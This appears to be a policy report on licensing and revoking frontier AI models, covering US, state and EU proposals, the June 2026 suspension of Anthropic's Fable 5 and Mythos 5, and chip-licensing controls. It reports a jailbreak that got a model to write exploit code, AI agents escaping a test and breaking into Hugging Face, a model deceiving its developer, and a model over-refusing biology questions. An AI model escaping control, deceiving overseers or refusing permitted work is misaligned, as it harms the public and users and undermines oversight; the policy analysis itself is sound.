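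Two frontier developers published their own proposals in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office. The office could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the company could go ahead without penalty. Khan objects that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission does not really control release, and that the rule would constrain companies least when the office was busiest. A time-limited extension after a missed deadline would avoid the second problem. OpenAI's proposal does spare companies from having a single government censor, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim, but it also gives them no license that the government could take away.

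Anthropic's proposal lists powers that lawmakers could give an agency. The agency could act if a company had not published the required safety reports, if its outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for any of these and forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

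Most of these triggers are breaches rather than disasters, as deterrence requires. The deterrent is weakened because the ban ends when the company corrects the problem. The delay could still be expensive if a rival released a better model in the meantime, but a company that expected to fix the problem in a week would have little to fear.

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying Reuters, reports that a company could challenge the decision in federal court and that the senators had not settled how much power the government would have. They had not published the bill's text.

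The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, covers models already in use. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running system. It had not become law by October.

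A power to stop unsafe models may be useful in an emergency, but it serves a different purpose from a stake. Under the Kill Switch Act, an incident triggers the power. A company that had followed every rule could lose its model as easily as one that had cheated, so the power rewards good conduct only to the extent that good conduct prevents incidents.

| Proposal | What the government could withdraw | Who would decide | Trigger |
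| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | Permission to train models, run large data centers or build applications | An independent commission, with an expert board for shutdowns | A dangerous model; no procedure for revoking a license |
| OpenAI | No permission | The company decides on release | None |
| Anthropic | Permission to release further models; in extreme cases, the use of existing ones | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Listed failings in reports or evaluations, or a finding of significant risk |
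| Senate draft | Permission to release a particular model | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | A judgment that the model is unsafe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The operation of a running model | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident |

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. ARI wants government standards, and a fair, clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a deployment when a developer breaks them. That would be close to a license that the government could revoke, restrict or suspend after a breach.

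### What American states can do

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main state laws on frontier AI. They require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess their models for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires an independent evaluation. California and New York dropped similar requirements from their bills before passing them.

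California and New York use civil penalties to enforce the duty to report incidents. The California law caps a penalty at $1 million per violation, so the firm in the example would have to pay the maximum 30,000 times before the penalties equaled the cost of the precaution. Publicity would probably hurt the firm more than the penalties. Perez found that neither law gives anyone the authority to interrupt a model, even after a company reports that the model was deceiving it and had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

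California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model and every copy or modified version under their control, and to state in advance when they would do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains a shutdown requirement. CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed, while those that resembled what companies were already doing became law.

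Coverage is also narrow. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. According to the public estimates that CSIS uses, only three models had passed that compute threshold by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more took between 10^25 and 10^26 calculations. These estimates are uncertain, but the count supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubts about such thresholds.

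Among the American laws that Perez examined, the closest thing to a power of revocation is in California's AI Transparency Act, which covers companies that license their AI systems to others. If a customer modifies a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the developer must revoke that customer's license within 96 hours. The developer, rather than a public authority, revokes the license, and the system keeps running for everyone else.

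Congress may replace some of these laws. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would require independent audits (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*) and override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Khan worries that if Congress cancels state law before a federal system is ready, developers will face neither for a while.

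### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act contains the nearest thing to a revocable license for a frontier model. A company does not need permission to put a general-purpose model on the European market, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to order the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Perez found no other binding provision that applies to general-purpose models themselves rather than to products built on them.

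The Act gives the Commission several options short of withdrawal. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself. It can also investigate after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. The Commission can ask for safety measures, and it can order the model off the market where it finds this "necessary and appropriate", a standard that leaves it a lot of discretion. After a hearing, the Commission can fine a company that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

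Suppose Europe accounts for a fifth of the $1,000 billion firm's value. If the firm obeys an order to take all its models off the European market, it loses $200 billion. If it defies the order, the largest single fine on its $60 billion of revenue is $1.8 billion. The legal sanction behind the order is therefore a fine capped far below the loss from obeying. Open defiance would still be difficult for a company with European offices and customers, and the Commission could presumably fine it again.

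The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers dispute how far this exemption goes. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from an internal test, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reading is that this was testing before release, so the Commission has no authority over it. Another is that it counts as testing "in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover, because the agents attacked a real company. But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. If the first reading is right, a developer could cause serious harm in a test without risking its access to the European market, at least for that conduct.

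Some Asian governments have related powers. Chinese regulators can order a generative AI service suspended if its provider refuses to correct a violation, although the rules mostly concern illegal content. Vietnamese officials can suspend or recall an AI system after a serious incident. China's rule is better suited to being a stake, because a provider that corrects its violations can usually keep its service running. But as with the American warning rule, a provider may be able to wait for the order before it complies.

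### What a company keeps after losing its license

A company that loses its license still has the weights. A regulator could order it to delete them, and the company could show that it had erased one copy, but it could not prove that no other copy existed. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require companies to preserve the weights and records of a model they had to stop. Keeping them would help investigators, and a company hoping to regain permission would want to keep them too.

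The surviving weights matter less for deterrence than for safety. The owners still lose the money that customers would have paid, because a company cannot secretly serve millions of customers, which would take large data centers and a way to bill them. But a thief or a small group of employees could run a copy for some harmful purpose without customers or much hardware. Stopping the official copy also may not stop everything it started. The programs that let a model act as an agent often run on other companies' servers, and Perez notes that they may carry out instructions the model has already issued.

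Revoking a license is least effective against a company that publishes its model weights, because anyone can download, modify and run the model, and no order to the developer can recall the copies. Khan points out that the developer also can't see what goes wrong with those copies. American export rules would not help much because they generally exempt published software. A license to publish weights would have to be a one-time approval for each model, given before publication.

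If the license belongs to the company rather than to a single model, a regulator can respond to a violation involving one published model by taking away the developer's right to train and sell others. This threat fails against a developer that plans to publish one model and close, or that never expected to make money from its models.

A ban on selling a model may still let the company use it internally. This could matter more as AI does more AI research, since a company might earn nothing from a model for a year and still use it to build a better one. European law has the same limitation. The Commission's power concerns the market, and the AI Act's preamble excludes models used only for internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

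Licenses could also cover training, as ControlAI proposes, and internal use. Inspectors would then need to see inside the company, because no customer would notice a breach. A sales ban would still hurt a company that needs revenue to pay for its computing, but it would do much less to a developer with a rich parent company or one that thought it was close to a decisive lead.

Finally, a company could move to a country that requires no license. This would do little to avoid a sales license, which can apply wherever the company is based. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any company that puts a model on the European market. A developer that left the United States to avoid an American sales license would have to give up its American customers, which is the same loss the license threatened. It could escape a training license by moving its data centers, if it could get enough chips abroad.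 A country with a small market and no control over chips would therefore have little to threaten a frontier developer with.

### Whether licenses protect the companies that already have them

Critics of licensing say that it protects established companies from competition. Smith, who favors licensing, warned that complicated or excessive rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms. Khan likewise argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint would act as a tollbooth for any startup trying to reach the frontier. The burden on startups would depend on where Congress set the threshold and who paid for compliance, neither of which the blueprint settles.

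One reply is that small companies would not need a license. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that train models using more than 10^25 calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. A developer spending a billion dollars a year on research can afford safety tests. This reply is weaker for a startup about to cross these thresholds, which must fund compliance before it has the profits of an established company.

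Barriers to entry also give a licensed developer more to lose, as they did for American banks, so a government might want to keep licenses scarce. But a company with few competitors is harder to shut down, because its customers have few alternatives.

Part of this trade-off is avoidable. Revocation hurts a company because it cannot easily get the license back or start again under another name. The law could bar a company that had lost its license, and the managers responsible, from applying for another for several years, while still granting a first license to any newcomer that met the conditions. Competition from newcomers would still reduce the profits that each license protects.

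## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

The United States does not license AI models, but on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use two of its models. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody that night, and the public version returned on July 1. The US government had never done this to a frontier developer before, so the episode is unusually direct evidence of what happens when a developer loses a permission.

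### From release to shutdown

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same system with different safeguards. In April, Anthropic had withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It shared that model only with selected organizations, which used it to repair their own systems under a program called Project Glasswing. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 and block those that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

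The government already distrusted Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded in a separate dispute over military uses of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecom company, of having ties to China. According to the White House, officials then threatened Anthropic with export controls. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that it cut off the telecom company without any such threat.

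Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also tests its models. In the week of the release, its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every frontier developer's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

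Accounts differ on how much the calls mattered. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global (2026) reported.

Officials spent the morning of Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At about 1 p.m., by the company's account, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not comply. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

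### How an export rule became a recall

An American company can normally serve foreign customers online without asking the government first. Commerce can change this for a single company by sending it a private notice, called an "is informed" letter, that certain exports need a license. It had often sent these letters to companies selling chips to China. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before making either model available to any foreign person, anywhere in the world.

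American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The license requirement therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting the models down for Americans too. A US official told Axios that Amodei, the company's chief executive, called Lutnick that night after realizing this, and that Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

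The order's legal basis was weak in several places. Lutnick cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, while the order covered nearly every foreigner. Commerce could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but its rules do not count potential access alone as a release of technology.

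Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's position persuasive. It argues that if officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and debate the technical merits afterward.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, and even a company that thinks it would win in court has to decide whether to risk them before a ruling. A body with doubtful authority can therefore withdraw a permission for a few weeks about as effectively as one with clear authority, at least if the company is law-abiding.

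### The government's account and Anthropic's

Officials said they feared that a jailbreak would let hostile users reach the hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. One told Axios that the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defenses, which might take a few weeks. The official said other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos.

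Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. One said the administration had asked the company to pause the release, without success. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic had not honored an executive order on AI and cybersecurity signed ten days earlier. A source familiar with their thinking described the company's first response as a refusal to do anything. Another source said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

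Anthropic disputes most of this. It says it told the government about the release beforehand and received explicit approval. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and called the results minor. It said it had warned at launch that people would find ways around some safeguards, because no developer knows how to prevent this completely. It argued that nobody could release a new model under the government's standard.

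The company also objected that the government had not followed a transparent process set out in a statute, which is how the company wants unsafe models to be blocked. It said that on June 12 it had received only verbal evidence.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was narrow. The company later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could still use other models to find what Amazon had found. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. But Anthropic ran its tests itself, and the government says it also ran tests, which it has not published.

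It is harder to judge whether a temporary halt was reasonable. On that Friday nobody could rule out that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one, and a few days offline would have done far less harm than a serious attack on banks or power companies. This argument is much weaker for a halt that lasted 18 days with no stated test for ending it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The first talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder, then took a leading part in the talks and Amodei stepped back to reduce friction. A US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and got the company to make more.

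On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

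Anthropic also set out four broader commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help test them.
- It will tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide a significant amount of compute for the government's testing and research.
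- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary security standard.

Some of this extended what the company already did, since it had been letting government partners test models before release for nearly two years. The new classifier and the offer of compute look more like concessions.

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a way to score jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers more than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, and was easy to find. Governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and the score could serve as one. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure.

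Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists Anthropic's commitments to detect and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring the license requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick gave no criteria for bringing it back and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the detailed terms are secret.

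This is close to a stake in the full sense. Anthropic has made promises, and Commerce can take something valuable away if it breaks them. The trouble is that Commerce can also take it away if "circumstances change", and a threat deters only to the extent that keeping the promise makes the loss less likely. The condition for deterrence given earlier, q × S > c, assumed that a firm that complied was safe. If it isn't, the condition becomes

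(q₁ − q₀) × S > c

where q₁ is the chance of losing the permission after a breach and q₀ is the chance of losing it anyway. Take the $1,000 billion firm and its $30 billion precaution again. A 10% chance of revocation for cheating was enough to make it comply. But if a firm that complies still has an 8% chance of losing its license, cheating adds only $20 billion to its expected loss, so the firm would do better to skip the precaution. An unpredictable holder can make a company very anxious without making it any more careful.

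### Executive Order 14409 and the review of new models

Officials accused Anthropic of not honoring Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

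The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Refusals were less likely after June 12. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's pathway.

OpenAI, the next developer with a major model ready, released its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it bad news. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration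 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events make the framework voluntary in name only, but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

OpenAI's case suggests that withdrawing one company's permission can change what its competitors do. If so, the power is a stronger deterrent than how often it is used would imply. But OpenAI might have agreed to the same request without Anthropic's example, since it was already talking to officials and had its own reasons to want their goodwill.

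The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not publish it. Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the contents, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The government would limit and log its employees' access to models under review, and officials from several agencies would run the review rather than a single office. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that companies at the White House meeting on August 4 agreed to the arrangement, but those not invited did not know its contents.

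The framework excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights, even though a government has to review those before release or not at all.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers. No statute had replaced it by early December. A developer that is not among the invited companies therefore cannot find out what it would have to do to keep its permission, and rules cannot deter a company that has not seen them.

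### What the suspension cost, and what it changed

Anthropic shut the models down less than five hours after receiving the letter. Customers reach them through Anthropic's own service or its cloud partners, so the company could cut everyone off without recalling any copies. A regulator following the notice requirements for ordinary American licenses would have taken much longer.

The direct cost was probably small. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days. The Weiss Ratings investor newsletter *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* put the company's annualized revenue above $65 billion in July. At that rate, stopping all sales for 18 days would have lost the company about $3.2 billion, or a third of 1% of the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May. The actual loss must have been well below that, not counting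 sales to customers who later went elsewhere.

Anthropic was still a private company, so there was no share price to show what investors thought the order would cost. The forecasting company FutureSearch published estimates from before and after the order in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

| FutureSearch's forecast | Before the order | After the order |
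| --- | --- | --- |
| Annualized revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Median market value 90 days after the share sale | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Market value in a bad case (a 10% chance of less) | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of a share sale by May 21, 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |

FutureSearch attributed the rise in the median to the high price of SpaceX's shares, not to the order. When Commerce lifted the controls, the bad-case value recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgments, but the pattern is plausible because a short suspension hardly affects a company's expected sales, while the possibility of a long or repeated one lowers its bad-case value.

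Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares only weeks before the suspension, so it had a lot to lose from an open-ended dispute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that this gave it a reason to settle beyond its direct business with the government. The same order might have had less effect a year earlier, before the filing.

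The risk remained after the controls ended. In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that similar government actions could recur and significantly harm its reputation however they ended, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). The company also warned of possible material losses of revenue, though that warning concerned the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic still went public in November at a valuation far above its May figure. Investors apparently accepted the risk, although nobody can say how much more they would have paid without it.

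The suspension also hurt customers. They had no notice and no say in the talks, and companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to switch to another model overnight. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted programming tasks more than before. A weaker model was available throughout, which limited the harm.

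The order changed Anthropic's conduct. Within three weeks the company had retrained a safeguard it considered adequate, offered the government compute and staff, and promised to share more information. It had let the 90-minute deadline in the government's earlier demand pass and gave way only when the letter arrived, either because it doubted that the government would act or because it thought the demand was wrong. The threat was easy to disbelieve because it was unprecedented, and the next developer to receive one will probably take it more seriously.

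But the government withdrew permission over a security concern, not because Anthropic had broken a safety commitment. Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence users might get hold of the models, according to the Dawn report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not accuse the company of violating its Responsible Scaling Policy or its testing agreement with the government. Officials did complain about the executive order, but it was voluntary, and they had not yet designed the framework it called for. The closest Anthropic came to a breach was refusing a request to pause, and it had never promised to pause on request.

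The case creates correspondingly vague incentives. Before June 12, Anthropic had no rule it could have followed to protect itself. It could have held the model back, or perhaps treated Amazon's report more seriously when officials called. One person familiar with the events told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. Deference may make developers safer if officials ask for sensible precautions, but a company that wants to please officials will do what they ask whether or not it reduces the risk.

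This kind of trigger could also discourage companies from looking for flaws. Amazon's researchers did useful work in testing Fable 5, and their report led to the shutdown of a product in which their employer had invested at least $13 billion. To its credit, Anthropic has since invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks, but any submission might now give the government a reason to act. Aviation regulators have long worried that pilots will not report their own mistakes if they expect to be punished for them. A rule that penalized a developer for hiding a serious jailbreak, or for failing to fix one in a reasonable time, would avoid most of this problem.

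A better test would come if Anthropic broke one of its June 30 commitments and Commerce brought back the license requirement for that reason. Outsiders might struggle to recognize such a case because they do not know the detailed terms of the commitments.

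## Chips and cloud capacity

When the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June, Anthropic still had its models' weights and could have kept serving customers by defying the order. A developer that loses its chips could not do this, because it cannot make money from its weights without data centers to run them.

Under conditional compute access, a developer can buy chips or use data-center capacity only while it meets certain conditions, such as a safety rule, and another party can withdraw access if it doesn't. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why chips suit this better than the other things AI companies need. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but a chip is a physical object whose holder can keep others from using it. A few companies also dominate the supply, with Nvidia leading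 in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing, and ASML in chipmaking machines.

A supplier or a government could withdraw compute in four ways:

- A chipmaker could refuse to sell the developer any more chips.
- A cloud company could end the contract under which the developer rents capacity.
- A government could order every supplier within its reach to stop dealing with the developer, as the United States did to the Chinese telecom company ZTE in 2018.
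- A licensing body could decline to renew a digital license that the developer's chips need in order to run at full speed.

A chipmaker can usually choose its customers, but a cloud company that ended a long contract early would owe damages unless the contract allowed it. A government can override contracts if it has the legal authority. It is doubtful that the US government has that authority when the developer is domestic.

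### Chips that need a renewable license

Chips with renewable licenses are still mostly a proposal, which O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing. A typical design would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and the means to recognize the licensing body's digital signature.
2. The licensing body sends the owner a license for that chip, a short signed file that allows a certain amount of computing or a certain period of use.
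3. The chip checks the signature. If it is genuine, the chip runs at full speed while a meter inside it counts the computing done or the time passed.
4. When the meter reaches the limit, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new license.

The scheme is "offline" because the chip does the checking itself and doesn't need a connection to the licensing body.

Unlike a cloud company, which has to act to cut a developer off, a licensing body has to act to keep it running. Licensing would also apply to chips the developer already owns, which no supplier can switch off today.

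If the licensing body stopped renewing a developer's chip licenses, how quickly the developer lost capacity would depend on how long the licenses last. With 90-day licenses whose expiry dates are spread evenly over its chips, the developer would lose about 1% of its original capacity a day and have none left after three months. Shorter licenses would work faster, but a clerical error or an attack on the licensing body's computers would then shut down innocent companies faster too.

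A milder measure than stopping the chips would be to limit how many can work together, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypted links could do. Such a limit should hurt training more than serving customers, because training a large model requires many chips connected by very fast links, while answering one request takes far fewer chips. A regulator could therefore delay a developer's next model without cutting off the hospitals that use the current one.

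Companies already sell products with some of these parts. Intel has sold server processors with features that stay off until the customer buys a certificate. Nvidia sells software that lets several virtual computers share one chip and slows down any that cannot get a license from a license server. But these products are meant to collect payment from customers who want to stay on good terms with the seller. A developer facing the loss of its business would have much more reason to attack the mechanism, and it would have the chips in its own building.

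The unsolved part is making a meter and a lock that survive this. O'Gara and colleagues list the components that such chips may need, among them:

- a secure meter
- a counter that only goes up, so that nobody can use an old license twice
- protected memory
- a clock with its own power supply, so that switching the chip off does not stop the time
- casing that resists or reveals tampering

They conclude that the designs still need much stronger protection against physical attack, especially if the attacker might be a government. The designs also have to keep the owner's work private and fit many kinds of chip and network. Nobody appears to sell an AI chip that meets all these requirements.

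Even a finished design would take time to have an effect, because the chips now in data centers lack most of these parts, though a change to their built-in software might add a weaker version. Anthropic's chip leases run for about five years, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), so some unlicensed chips would stay in use for about that long. But if a developer tripled its capacity in two years using only licensed chips, two thirds of its capacity would need licenses by then.

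### What a cutoff costs, and how soon

How much a cutoff hurts depends largely on whether it takes away chips the developer is using or chips it was expecting to get.

| Withdrawal | What the developer loses | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaker refuses further sales | Growth, and eventually replacements for old chips | Months to years |
| Cloud company ends a contract | The capacity it rents from that company | When the notice period ends |
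| Government orders suppliers to stop | New chips from all of them, and rented capacity if the order covers it | Possibly at once |
| Licensing body stops renewing | Speed on every licensed chip, including those it owns | As the licenses expire |

Anthropic ran short of chips in the first half of 2026 and limited how much customers could use. It had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported that Anthropic raised the limits as soon as it had rented a new data center in May. A developer that can't get new chips therefore turns away business, even if it keeps the chips it has.

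Losing access to chips and cloud capacity would hurt shareholders before it reduced revenue. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its market value of $1.75 trillion was about 26 times that revenue annualized, so most of its price rests on growth that has not happened yet. If Nvidia, Google and Amazon all announced that they would sell it nothing more, its revenue might not change the next month, but its share price would presumably fall that day.

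Losing capacity already in use cuts a developer's revenue at once but, unlike losing a license, also cuts its costs. *Anthropic, Amended*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion in the third quarter. That is $3.3 billion a month, against monthly revenue of about $5.7 billion. If every supplier cut Anthropic off and stopped billing it, it would lose about $2.4 billion a month on balance. If a regulator suspended all its models instead, it would lose the revenue and still owe most of the rent. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft commit Anthropic to at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. A month's suspension could therefore cost more than twice as much cash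 as a month without chips.

Either way, the bigger loss would be customers who do not come back. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. During the June suspension they could switch to Anthropic's other models, but if the company lost all its compute, they would have no Anthropic model to switch to.

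### Many suppliers, smaller stakes

Developers have strong reasons to avoid depending on one supplier, whether or not anyone is threatening them. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and spent years building software that spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Google is to receive at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, while SpaceX could receive up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic's commitments of all kinds came to $895.4 billion by November.

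These are sums for the coming years, and Anthropic is less diversified today than they suggest. In the third quarter, about $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill went on short-term contracts. SpaceX received about $5.0 billion in the same quarter from a single customer it did not name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relays a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. Neither company's filings connect the two sums, as Cape Fear Advisors notes, but if they are the same money, one supplier received about half of what Anthropic spent on compute. (Its share of the actual capacity would be lower, because short-term compute costs more.)

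Some of the planned capacity may also never arrive. About $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier getting financing or a building permit, or no one using a right to cancel. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic has more room for error than smaller developers because it has diversified its compute. But the analyst distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power.

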